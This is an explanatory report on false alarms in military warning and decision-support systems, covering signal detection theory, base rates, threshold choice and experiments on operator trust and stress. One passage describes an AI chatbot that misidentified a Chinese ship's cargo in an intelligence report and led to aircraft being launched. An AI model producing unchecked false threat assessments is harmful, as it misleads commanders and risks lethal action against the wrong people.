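# Reducing False Alarms and Other Avoidable Stressors in Military Decision-Support Systems

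## Military decision support, false alarms and avoidable stress

A military decision-support system detects, classifies, warns or recommends, while a person makes the decision or can overrule the system. Armed forces use these systems when events move too fast, or data accumulate too quickly, for people to cope unaided. A helicopter crew cannot scan the whole landscape for missile launches, and an analyst cannot read every intercepted message. The systems make mistakes, including false alarms, which are warnings or identifications of threats that are not there, and misses, which are real threats for which the system gives no warning.

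Most false alarms end with nothing happening, so their harm is easy to underestimate. The crew still has to stop other work to deal with one, and for a few seconds they believe that someone is trying to kill them. After enough false alarms, people may respond to the next warning late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Some false alarms also have more direct consequences because somebody acts on them.

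Much of the research on alarms comes from civilian work. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, draws lessons for air traffic control from hospitals, nuclear plants and cockpits. Its vocabulary applies well to military systems, but it is less certain that its findings do, because civilian air traffic controllers don't work under enemy fire.

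### Four kinds of system

A missile-warning sensor on an aircraft has the shortest path from input to action. *Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS)*, an evaluation by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes one such sensor for US Army helicopters. Several infrared cameras feed a processor, which checks the images for signs of a missile or other hostile fire. The system then warns the crew and, at the same time, cues a flare dispenser and an infrared jammer to throw a heat-seeking missile off course. These missiles are fired from a soldier's shoulder or the back of a vehicle, so the crew may have only seconds. With the flares and jammer already cued, the crew must manoeuvre, look for the launch point and decide whether to continue the mission. The testers collected data on the false alarm rate and on timely detection, but DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified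 report, which is a recurring difficulty with operational evidence on these systems.

A ship's air-defence combat system takes in much more data and involves a whole room of people. *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support* (Chalmers, 1998) describes the system on a Canadian patrol frigate. It combines data from the ship's own sensors with data sent by cooperating ships and aircraft to produce a tactical picture, a display of tracks that each represent a contact operators follow from first detection onwards. The team has to identify each track, judge whether it threatens the ship, and respond within the rules of engagement, which can mean anything from pointing another sensor at the contact to firing a missile. Chalmers thought the systems of his day gave operators little help with the decision itself, and he wanted automated tracking, threat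 analysis and weapon assignment subject to a human veto. Ships have gained a good deal of automation since 1998, but operators still face the same dilemma. If they hesitate, a missile may hit the ship, but if they react quickly to something that only looks like a threat, they may kill the wrong people. Chalmers's example was the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

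An automated target recogniser searches imagery or radar returns for the kinds of object its designers want it to find, and marks likely matches, usually with a label and a score. The operator has to confirm or reject each mark. A false alarm might be a farm vehicle labelled as a rocket launcher. Newer tools do something similar across many sources at once. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported for CNN that during the war with Iran the US military used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to sift satellite and signals data and flag potential targets for commanders. Such a nomination is harder for a commander to check than a box drawn round a truck in an image, because the evidence may lie in several places.

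The fourth kind of system, an AI tool that drafts intelligence assessments, produces prose rather than an alarm tone or a flashing symbol. An analyst enters a question and some data, then has to check the resulting text against the underlying intelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes what can happen without that check. In the spring of 2026 a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to put the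 result into the standard report format. Officials found the error only when they looked more closely at the intelligence, by which time military aircraft were in the air. The story rests on four people who spoke to CNN, and the other press accounts retell it. As with the missile warnings and radar tracks, a system identified a threat that was not there, and people began to act on it.

### Stress from the mission and stress from the system

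People who use these systems would be under stress even if every system worked perfectly. Enemy fire is frightening, and a missile's flight time limits how long anyone can think. Chalmers noted that coastal waters are especially hard for a warship because there is little room, attacks can come from shore with almost no notice, and fishing boats, freighters and airliners crowd the area. These are all sources of mission stress, and changing a display cannot remove them.

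System-added stress comes from the equipment. False alarms are the obvious source. Others are nuisance alarms (correct by their own rule but of no use to the operator), repeated alerts about one event, displays that contradict each other, and faults that the equipment does not reveal. *Operator Stress and Display Design*, a set of guidelines for people working under time pressure, opens with an imagined scene in which several of these occur together. It is some hours past midnight, and the operators are tired and bored when one warning sounds, then another, then a cascade. The information they need is in the system but scattered across many displays, and teamwork starts to break down as they look for it. The scene is an illustration rather than proof, but it shows how a real emergency and a badly arranged set of warnings can together be worse than either alone.

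Designers can end up with too many alerts by adding them one at a time. Ruskin and colleagues cite counts of about 188 possible cockpit alerts in the Boeing 707 and about 455 in the later 747. Each addition was presumably sensible on its own, but the same review points to research in which even perfectly reliable alarms raised operators' stress during an abnormal event, particularly when the operator had already noticed the problem and was dealing with it.

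False alarms can lead people to disable an alarm, creating a hidden fault. Ruskin and colleagues note that the combustible-gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, had been disabled for a year so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night. Anyone on board who took its silence as a sign of safety was relying on an alarm that could not warn them.

System-added stress is separated from other stress because it is the only kind that can be designed away. The distinction takes some care. Radar echoes from a coastline are part of the ship's operating environment, but a false track produced by those echoes is a system-added stressor, because a better sensor or different processing of the same data might have avoided it.

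### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Any system that either raises an alarm or does not can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For a missile-warning sensor they look like this:

| | The sensor gives a warning | The sensor gives no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **A missile is in flight** | Hit: the crew gets the warning and flares go out | Miss: the crew flies on undefended |
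| **No missile is in flight** | False alarm: flares go out for nothing and the crew breaks off to react | Correct rejection: the crew flies on undisturbed |

Two properties of the system settle how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates threats from harmless cases. The threshold is the amount of evidence at which it raises an alarm. Lower the threshold and the sensor will catch more missiles, but it will also react to more things that are not missiles. (Ruskin and colleagues use "sensitivity" for correct activation of an alarm, which is closer to the hit rate. The two senses are easy to confuse, because a lower threshold raises the hit rate without making the detector any better at telling the cases apart.)

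Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind these terms, puts numbers on both. Write H for the hit rate, the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and F for the share of harmless cases that do. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

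A larger d′ means better separation. A larger c means that the system needs more evidence before it raises an alarm.

An experiment shows the difference between sensitivity and threshold. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, which was present half the time. Before each image in the aided rounds, a red or green cue indicated "threat" or "no threat". Two of the cueing systems had the same sensitivity, a d′ of 1.93, and opposite thresholds. We can calculate from the cues' accuracy figures that the high-threshold system caught about 69% of the targets and raised an alarm on about 8% of the harmless images, while the low-threshold system caught about 92% and raised an alarm on about 31%. Neither was the better detector, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a miss and a false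 alarm would each do. Missing a missile could do so much harm that designers have good reason to set the threshold low. To reduce both misses and false alarms, they need a higher d′.

In the literature, "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm (F) or the share of alarms that are false. Confusing the two can make a good system look bad. Here the term means F, and the share of alarms that are true is called positive predictive value. For the low-threshold cue above, F is 31%, and 25% of alarms are false. These figures are close only because half the images contained a target. Where real threats are rare, as missiles are on most flights, a sensor can react to a very small share of harmless cases and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because harmless cases far outnumber real threats.

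### Nuisance alarms, compliance, reliance and trust

A nuisance alarm follows its rule correctly but calls for no action by the operator. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a conflict alert that is accurate but useless because the controller already knows that one of two converging aircraft will turn away in time. For intrusion sensors, however, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuisance Alarm* defines the term as an alarm from a known cause unrelated to any intrusion, such as wind or thunder. In this report, an intruder alarm caused by wind counts as a false alarm. Operators may not care much about the distinction in the moment. Ruskin and colleagues observe that trust suffers whenever people perceive an alarm as false, even if the system worked as designed. For example, someone who sets off a smoke detector by burning toast tends to blame the detector.

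In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting as the system advises when it raises an alarm, from reliance, which is taking no precaution while the system is silent. A pilot who turns sharply on hearing a missile warning is complying, and one who stops looking out of the window because there has been no warning is relying. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues found that changing the reliability of a "no threat" cue had no detectable effect on compliance, but when a quarter of the "threat" cues were false, reliance disappeared as well. The participants were students searching for digits, with feedback after every trial, so the size of the effect may not transfer to a cockpit. Still, the result suggests that false alarms can also make people less willing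 to rely on the system when it is silent.

Trust is a separate thing from either behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator can trust a system and still not use it, for want of time, say, so a count of how often people follow the alarms is an imperfect measure of what they think of it. (Lee and See also use "reliance" more broadly than Meyer does, for any use of automation.)

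Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The students in the digit experiment trusted the better cues too little. They averaged a d′ of 2.39 with those cues in their best round, but would have been more accurate, with a d′ of 3.03, if they had simply done what the cues indicated.

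Reducing false alarms may therefore not be enough. In 2005, the US Army put a new missile-warning system on about 68 aircraft for combat operations, then stopped using it because of a high false alarm rate. DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)* reports that the Army brought the system back after additional training, monitored it closely and sped up a software upgrade. The Army also adopted software tailored to current operations, with a shorter list of threats to detect. DOT&E did not report how far false alarms fell, how the crews performed afterwards or whether they believed the warnings. Other evidence is needed to show which measures reduce false alarms and other avoidable errors, and how the reduction affects operators' performance and trust.

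## Why accurate detectors still raise mostly false alarms

A detector's accuracy figure includes all the harmless contacts that correctly trigger no alarm. The operator hears only the alarms, and when threats are rare, nearly all of those can be false.

### Positive predictive value when threats are rare

The share of alarms that are true, positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F and the base rate p, which is the share of all cases that are real threats:

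PPV = (H × p) / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are threats and trigger an alarm, and the denominator is the share that trigger an alarm whether or not they are threats. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose a ship's combat system examines 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. If its hit rate is 95% and its false alarm rate is 5%, it will flag 9 or 10 of the hostile contacts and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Under 2% of its alarms will be true, although it will have classified 95% of the contacts correctly.

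Working in odds gives the same result. Before any alarm, the odds that a given contact is hostile are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by H/F, here 19, which brings them to about 1 to 53. An operator who treats the alarm as noise is therefore ignoring useful information, but because the starting odds are so low, the contact is still probably not hostile. For true alarms to outnumber false ones, H/F would have to exceed 999, so a detector with a 95% hit rate would need a false alarm rate below about 0.1%.

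Base rates can be far lower than one in a thousand. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, cite an estimate that an explosives detector the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering for luggage would raise 5 million false alarms for every true one. The detector had the same hit and false alarm rates as the combat system above, so the estimate implies roughly one bomb in every 95 million bags.

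*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997), the best-known analysis of the problem, showed that even a sensitive car collision warning that rarely goes off in harmless events would give mostly false alarms, because impending collisions are so rare. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Parasuraman and Hancock did the calculation for a detector with a d′ of 5, much better than the combat system's 3.29, and a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 0.5% and a hit rate of 99.2%. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one alarm in 6 is true. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one in 50 is true. If the designer then loosens the threshold to catch 99.9% of impending collisions, only one alarm in 286 is true at that lower base rate.

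They also tried a base rate taken from traffic. Sensors in a highway in Albuquerque had recorded the speed and spacing of 35,689 pairs of vehicles, and a simulation based on those records gave 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. At that rate, if a detector caught 99.99% of impending collisions and reacted to only 0.01% of harmless events, about one in three of its alarms would still be false. The base rate is the weak part of this calculation, as Parasuraman and Hancock acknowledged, because drivers' own braking had already prevented an unknown number of collisions. The true rate of dangerous events is presumably higher, so the share of false alarms would be somewhat lower.

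Military base rates are at least as uncertain, and they change with the situation. In a trial where half the contacts are hostile, the combat system in the example would have a PPV of 95%. On a patrol where one in a thousand is hostile, the same system at the same settings would have a PPV under 2%. A test report that gives only the share of alarms that were true is therefore a poor guide to what a crew will experience. Evaluators need to report H and F separately and apply the base rate they expect on operations.

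The number of false alarms also depends on how many decisions a detector makes. A missile-warning sensor monitors continuously rather than checking a fixed list of contacts. If it made one decision a second, it would have 7,200 chances to raise a false alarm during a two-hour flight, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about seven.

### A stricter threshold or a better detector

Suppose the navy in the example wants to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. It can raise its current detector's threshold or get a detector with higher sensitivity. The table assumes the equal-variance normal model, in which the evidence from harmless and hostile contacts follows two bell curves of the same width, with means d′ standard deviations apart.

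| | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hostile contacts flagged, of 10 | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original detector** | 3.29 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |
| **Same detector, stricter threshold** | 3.29 | 76% | 0.5% | 7.6 | about 50 | 13% |
| **More sensitive detector** | 4.22 | 95% | 0.5% | 9.5 | about 50 | 16% |

Both changes remove nine false alarms in ten. An operator would need a long run of alarms to tell them apart, since their PPVs are 13% and 16%. But with the stricter threshold, the system misses between two and three of the ten hostile contacts, while the better detector misses only one in twenty. An upgrade advertised as having a lower false alarm rate could be either kind, and only the hit rate shows which.

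Even with the better detector, about five in six alarms are false. Higher sensitivity is worth having, but at this base rate it isn't enough to make most alarms true.

### The rule for the best threshold

If a navy can't get a better detector, it has to decide where to set the threshold of the one it has. Signal detection theory has a rule for this, which Swets and colleagues trace to work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954:

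best threshold = (harmless cases ÷ hostile cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold here is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be if the contact is hostile than if it is harmless. (In the equal-variance model, it equals e raised to the power d′ × c, where c is the threshold measure used earlier, so c = 0 gives a ratio of 1.) The full version adds the benefit of a correct rejection to the harm of a false alarm, and the benefit of a hit to the harm of a miss.

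An alarm is worth raising when the expected harm of staying silent (the probability that the contact is hostile times the harm of a miss) exceeds the expected harm of a needless alarm. The threshold for raising one is higher when threats are rare, because nearly all the evidence then comes from harmless contacts, and lower when a miss would do great harm.

In the 10,000-contact example, the first ratio is 999. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the best threshold would also be 999, and the detector would miss about two thirds of the hostile contacts. If a miss were 999 times as bad, the best threshold would be 1, which is the original detector's setting. The stricter setting in the table has a threshold of about 21, which is best if a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. Between the original and stricter settings, the original does less total harm if a miss is more than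 about 240 times as bad as a false alarm.

A low alert threshold seems easy to justify for a missile warning, since a miss can kill the whole crew. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. Procurement also encourages low thresholds. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false alarm rate, and manufacturers were willing to comply.

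When a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule requires an alarm for a contact with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile. A stream of mostly false alarms can therefore come from sound equipment and careful design.

However, the threshold will be wrong if the harm from each kind of error is misjudged, and the harm from a false alarm is easy to underestimate. Swets and colleagues point out that one airliner circling in response to a wind-shear alarm can put extra strain on a busy airport's controllers for several hours. In air defence, the harm depends on what the crew does next. A false identification does very little harm if the crew only points another sensor at the contact, but if they fire, they may destroy an airliner full of passengers, and that risk largely removes the argument for a low threshold.

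### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, whether it is the first of the month or the five hundredth, but people remember the earlier ones. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply the same kind of reasoning to the shepherd boy of the fable. At their prices, turning out six villagers for an hour costs $60, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false. The policy is rational by this calculation, but the villagers would not put up with so many false alarms.

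*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) suggests that people can have good reason to respond slowly to alarms that are usually false. In its experiment, participants did a tracking task while a detector gave occasional warnings. Bonuses and penalties depended on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to the warnings. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. When the proportion was in between, their response times fell into a fast group and a slow group. These strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards on offer. If that holds outside the laboratory, telling crews to take every alarm seriously won't solve the problem, because a slow response can be a sensible use of limited attention.

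A simple way to bring this into the choice of threshold is to multiply the hit rate by the operator's response rate, the share of alarms on which the operator acts. The product is the share of threats that the detector flags and the operator acts on:

- looser threshold: 0.95 × response rate
- stricter threshold: 0.76 × response rate

If operators responded equally to alarms under both thresholds, the looser one would stop more threats. The stricter one stops more only if the response rate under the looser threshold is below about 80% of the rate under the stricter one (0.76 ÷ 0.95). For instance, if a crew acts on 90% of alarms under the stricter threshold, it would have to act on fewer than 72% under the looser one for the stricter threshold to stop more threats. This comparison favors the looser threshold because it assigns no penalty to the extra 450 false alarms.

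It also assumes that the operator never spots a threat without the system's help. A lookout or a second radar operator will sometimes notice a threat that the system misses. This favours the stricter threshold because its additional misses do less harm. If the crew acts on every alarm from the stricter system and would spot half of the threats that either system missed, the break-even point rises from 80% to about 90%.

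A further assumption is that operators respond at the same rate to true and false alarms, which is reasonable only if they cannot tell them apart. In an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students who could check a gauge behind each alarm agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. At those rates, the looser threshold would have passed the 80% test easily. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) found that people who had no means of checking responded to over 90% of alarms when at least 70% were true, and below that responded roughly in proportion to the share they believed to be true. If crews behaved like that at PPVs of 2% and 13%, the stricter threshold would do far better, but neither system would be much use. This extrapolates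 a long way from the experiment, though, because its lowest PPV was 10%. Wrongly ignoring an alarm also lost a participant only two points, the same as wrongly acting on one, whereas a helicopter crew has much more to lose by ignoring a missile warning.

The multiplication also applies only to what the human does. If the warning system releases flares automatically, it does so whether or not the crew believes the alarm, and the cry-wolf effect applies to the crew's manoeuvre and search for the launch point.

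More elaborate models of threshold choice include people's memory of earlier alerts. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté‐Cornell, 1986) treats people's response to an alert as depending on how good they remember earlier alerts to be. It also examines the trade-off between false alerts and lead time, since waiting for more evidence makes a warning more reliable but leaves less time to use it. A shoulder-fired missile leaves hardly any time to wait. In flood warning, *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* models public trust as rising and falling with the forecasters' recent record, and finds that more false alarms reduce preparation and increase damage.

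A blunter remedy is to require a minimum PPV. Parasuraman and Hancock recommended this in their chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua, and thought the minimum should be above 50% if people were to attend to the alarms. In their example, reaching a PPV of 80% with a d′ of 5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000 requires a threshold of at least 181. That lowers the hit rate from 99.2% to about 93%. By the cost rule, a threshold that high is right only if a miss is about five or six times as bad as a false alarm. Such a threshold may suit warnings of minor car collisions, but it is hard to defend for missile warnings unless crews really do ignore a system whose alarms are mostly false.

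### Choosing a threshold for the detector and operator together

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already described the problem more generally, treating the automated detector and the human as two monitors in one system. The detector raises an alarm based on its data, and the human then examines the situation and confirms or rejects the alarm. Both have noisy information that partly overlaps, so whatever misleads the detector may also mislead the human.

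Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector by itself the best balance of hits and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the detector and human together. Combined performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the person's monitoring strategy, and they concluded that adjusting the detector to the operator's workload could improve it greatly. A low threshold does little harm when an operator has one alarm to examine and nothing else to do, because they can sort true from false quite well, but an operator with ten alarms waiting and a ship to defend can't give each one the same scrutiny.

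The best alert threshold is therefore sometimes a lenient one. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. When the researchers lowered the alert threshold so that false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one, the pilots complied less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe took this to justify accepting more false alarms. But more than half of the aircraft in their experiment were in conflict, so with the simple on-off alert 72% of the alarms were still true at the lower threshold, compared with 78% at the higher one. The experiment therefore didn't test how pilots respond to a system whose alarms are nearly always false.

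## How false alarms affect stress, attention and task performance

A false alarm disrupts an operator's work even when the operator correctly dismisses it. How much it does so depends on what the operator was doing when it sounded and how hard it was to check. Repeated false alarms also change how operators respond to later alarms, and sometimes how they behave while the system is silent.

### From an alarm to a worse decision

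A false alarm can contribute to a mistake about a different aircraft, even when the operator correctly dismisses the alarm. Suppose an operator on a frigate is tracking two aircraft approaching the ship when the system marks a third as hostile. Startled, the operator turns from the first two to check the third's altitude, speed and radar emissions, and decides after half a minute that it is an airliner. By then the first two have moved, and the operator has to work out again where each is heading. An operator who is still tense may concentrate on the nearer one and forget the other.

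No experiment described here followed people through that whole sequence. Researchers have measured parts of it, mostly in volunteers who faced electric shocks or computer tasks rather than missile attacks.

In 1971 Hess and Breznitz measured the heart rates of 96 people who waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. In such experiments, fear tends to rise when people learn of the threat, subside, and rise again as the shock approaches. Half of the participants also did another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. They relaxed when it ended, and their heart rates indicated less fear of the shock than those of the people who had only waited. An operator who has just dealt with one emergency may relax in the same way as the next one arrives, although the participants could do nothing about the shock except wait for it.

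A single convincing false alarm can also leave people anxious after they learn the truth. In January 2018, authorities in Hawaii mistakenly warned of an incoming missile. ISHN's *How we react to stress* summarises a study of local Twitter users before, during and after the warning. Once they knew it was false, the most anxious users calmed down faster than the less anxious ones, and the lead author, Nickolas Jones, suggested that the effect may linger in some people. These were civilians who believed, perhaps for the first time, that a missile was coming, unlike a crew that has already experienced dozens of false alarms.

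### Fear fades with repetition, and so does protection

Breznitz ran the best-known experiments on cancelled threats and collected them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, and he called this drop in fear the false alarm effect. In one version, three warnings filled the three minutes before the shock, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

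Cancelled threats affected protective behaviour as well as fear. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between them depended on when people decide to protect themselves, so in his next experiment he used instructions to control when they had to decide. Other experiments in the book varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, or tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm would restore the warning's credibility.

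These results suggest that the first few false alarms may frighten a crew, but later ones may hardly raise anyone's pulse. A crew that no longer feels afraid may also be slower to protect itself, so an evaluator who measured only stress could give a good mark to a warning system that everyone had learned to ignore. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that public warnings also become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance when the hazard has many false alarms.

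### What acute stress does to attention and memory

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, summarise earlier research showing that acute stress narrows people's attention to a few things and impairs their working memory, which holds only about four items at best. Moderate stress can improve performance, so the damage comes mainly when stress is overwhelming.

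Conklin and colleagues discuss a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks contacts, plans weapon use and, in their proposal, also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. Many of the alerts on that display come from misconfigured software. The crew can fix some of these faults, others have to wait for a shore depot, and a few alerts never clear. Conklin and colleagues expect the technician to stop paying attention to the display, and they point out that workload is highest in shallow, crowded water, where a real intrusion would also do the most damage. They hypothesize that these conditions measurably worsen the technician's judgement of the alerts, but they haven't tested this.

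Newman, Yee and colleagues provide more direct evidence about memory in *Out of fright, out of mind*. Participants saw a face paired with a description of the person's character, then a signal that the description was true or false. Sometimes a warning of an imminent electric shock followed. Under that threat, people were worse at remembering that a description was false. An operator who learns during an attack that a "hostile" track is really an airliner could perhaps make the same kind of mistake, remembering the label and forgetting the correction. Remembering descriptions of faces is very different from monitoring radar tracks, but forgetting a correction would be particularly dangerous in air defence.

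Hancock and Szalma's night-shift scene in *Operator Stress and Display Design* shows how these effects might build on one another. If stress reduces how much of a display operators can take in, information scattered across screens becomes even harder to piece together. It therefore seems sensible to design displays for stressed operators. It is unclear from the scene how much of the stress comes from the false warnings and how much from the emergency itself.

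Hospitals offer a civilian comparison. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. They also cite evidence that staff respond more slowly to real events as a result. At that frequency, constant interruption is probably a bigger problem than fright, because people can't keep being startled every few minutes for a whole shift.

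Researchers have measured arousal and poorer memory under threat, and the alarm experiments below add measurements of slower responses and extra checking. The evidence is weakest for what happens when people return to their earlier task. It is reasonable to think that leftover stress from a false alarm makes them worse at it, but this is an inference from separate findings.

### What Meyer's model predicts

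Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance leads to different predictions for false alarms and misses. Wiczorek and colleagues reason that an operator who hears an alarm should care only about how often alarms are correct (the positive predictive value), while an operator whose system is silent should care only about how often silence is correct (the negative predictive value).

If a system is prone to false alarms, people will probably respond to its alarms more slowly or less often, but continue their other work between alarms. If it is prone to misses, they will probably respond promptly to alarms but keep checking the raw data between them, so their other work will suffer.

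On this model, a low threshold makes the absence of an alarm more trustworthy. In the earlier example of a combat system with 10,000 contacts, about one unflagged contact in 19,000 is hostile at the original, lower threshold, compared with about one in 4,100 at the stricter setting. An operator could then concentrate more on other work, but each extra false alarm interrupts that work. Wickens and Colcombe point out that these two effects oppose each other, which may be why earlier experiments disagreed about whether a lower threshold helps or harms people's other work.

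### An experiment in which false alarms did more harm than misses

Dixon and colleagues tested the model with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students had to follow a drifting target with a joystick and press a key whenever a gauge went out of its safe range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read by having students add the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, then compare the total with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

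Four groups of eight students took part. One group had no help with the gauge, and another had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the students using them knew which kind of error to expect.

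| Help with the gauge | Accuracy at detecting failures (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| **Perfect alarm** | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| **Alarm with many false alarms** | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| **Alarm with many misses** | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

As predicted, students with the miss-prone alarm responded quickly when it sounded (0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm), but they tracked the target less well because they had to watch the gauge. False alarms reduced compliance, also as predicted. Students whose alarm was prone to them took more than twice as long to respond as those with no alarm. They usually still agreed with the true alarms, so the delay suggests that they were checking the gauge first.

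The model did not predict the effect of false alarms on tracking. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users had no need to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet they tracked worse than students with the perfect alarm or no alarm. False alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance. Tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone system and 182 with the miss-prone one, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that false alarms did more harm overall than misses therefore comes mainly from the gauge task, where users of the false-alarm-prone system were slower and less accurate.

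Dixon and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the loss of reliance:

- The repeated alarms may have disrupted attention even after they stopped.
- Because a false alarm is much more noticeable than a miss, people may have decided that the whole system was unreliable.
- The students may have been looking at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alarm quickly. If so, the strategy didn't work, because they were the slowest group.

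The digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. False alarms reduced reliance there too, although the cues and feedback made misses just as easy to notice as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people may be more afraid of missing something themselves than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about a system makes them unwilling to rely on it when it gives no alarm.

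Danger seems to strengthen the effect of false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer varied how risky a situation appeared and let participants check for more information after each indication from an alarm system. Higher risk increased checking with every system, but most with the one prone to false alarms. At high risk, participants using that system checked more often after both alarms and silence, whereas those using a miss-prone system checked often only after silence. If this carries over to combat, operators there will be less able to disregard false alarms than students in a safe laboratory.

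However, the alarm that Dixon and colleagues used was very poor. It sounded on every trial with a failure and on 80% of trials without one, so hearing it raised the odds of a failure by only a quarter. The experiment shows that bad automation can be worse than none, but it is less informative about a good detector with a low threshold.

### An experiment in which more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots, by contrast, did better with the lower threshold. In two experiments, each with 12 pilots, they used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target in the middle of the screen, a simple stand-in for flying. A small traffic display in the top right corner showed other aircraft. A new one appeared every ten seconds, up to 80 in each 14-minute session, with never more than four on the screen at once. Pilots who thought an aircraft would come within three nautical miles clicked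 on it to show which way it should turn. The researchers asked the pilots to give tracking slightly more weight than the traffic task.

An alert helped the pilots find conflicts, and they knew it could miss conflicts or give false alarms. In the first experiment, it was right about 75% of the time, with 10 false alarms and 10 misses in each session. In the second, the alert threshold was lower, and there were 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Within each experiment, the researchers also varied how difficult the tracking was, whether the alert was a coloured border or a spoken warning, and whether it had two or three levels.

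Pilots' tracking error was about 11% lower with the false-alarm-prone alert. Meyer's model would predict this if the pilots felt less need to watch the traffic display between alerts. With this alert, they were also far better at telling conflicts from harmless passes, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89.

The cry-wolf effect was inconsistent. Pilots responded about a second later when tracking was easy, and a similar delay with the three-level alert was statistically marginal. Over all conditions, response times didn't differ significantly. Wickens and Colcombe also compared responses to conflicts that the alert had caught with responses to those it had missed. With the two-level alert, this comparison suggested more compliance and more reliance at the lower threshold. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a lower threshold can help people's other work than that it reduces compliance.

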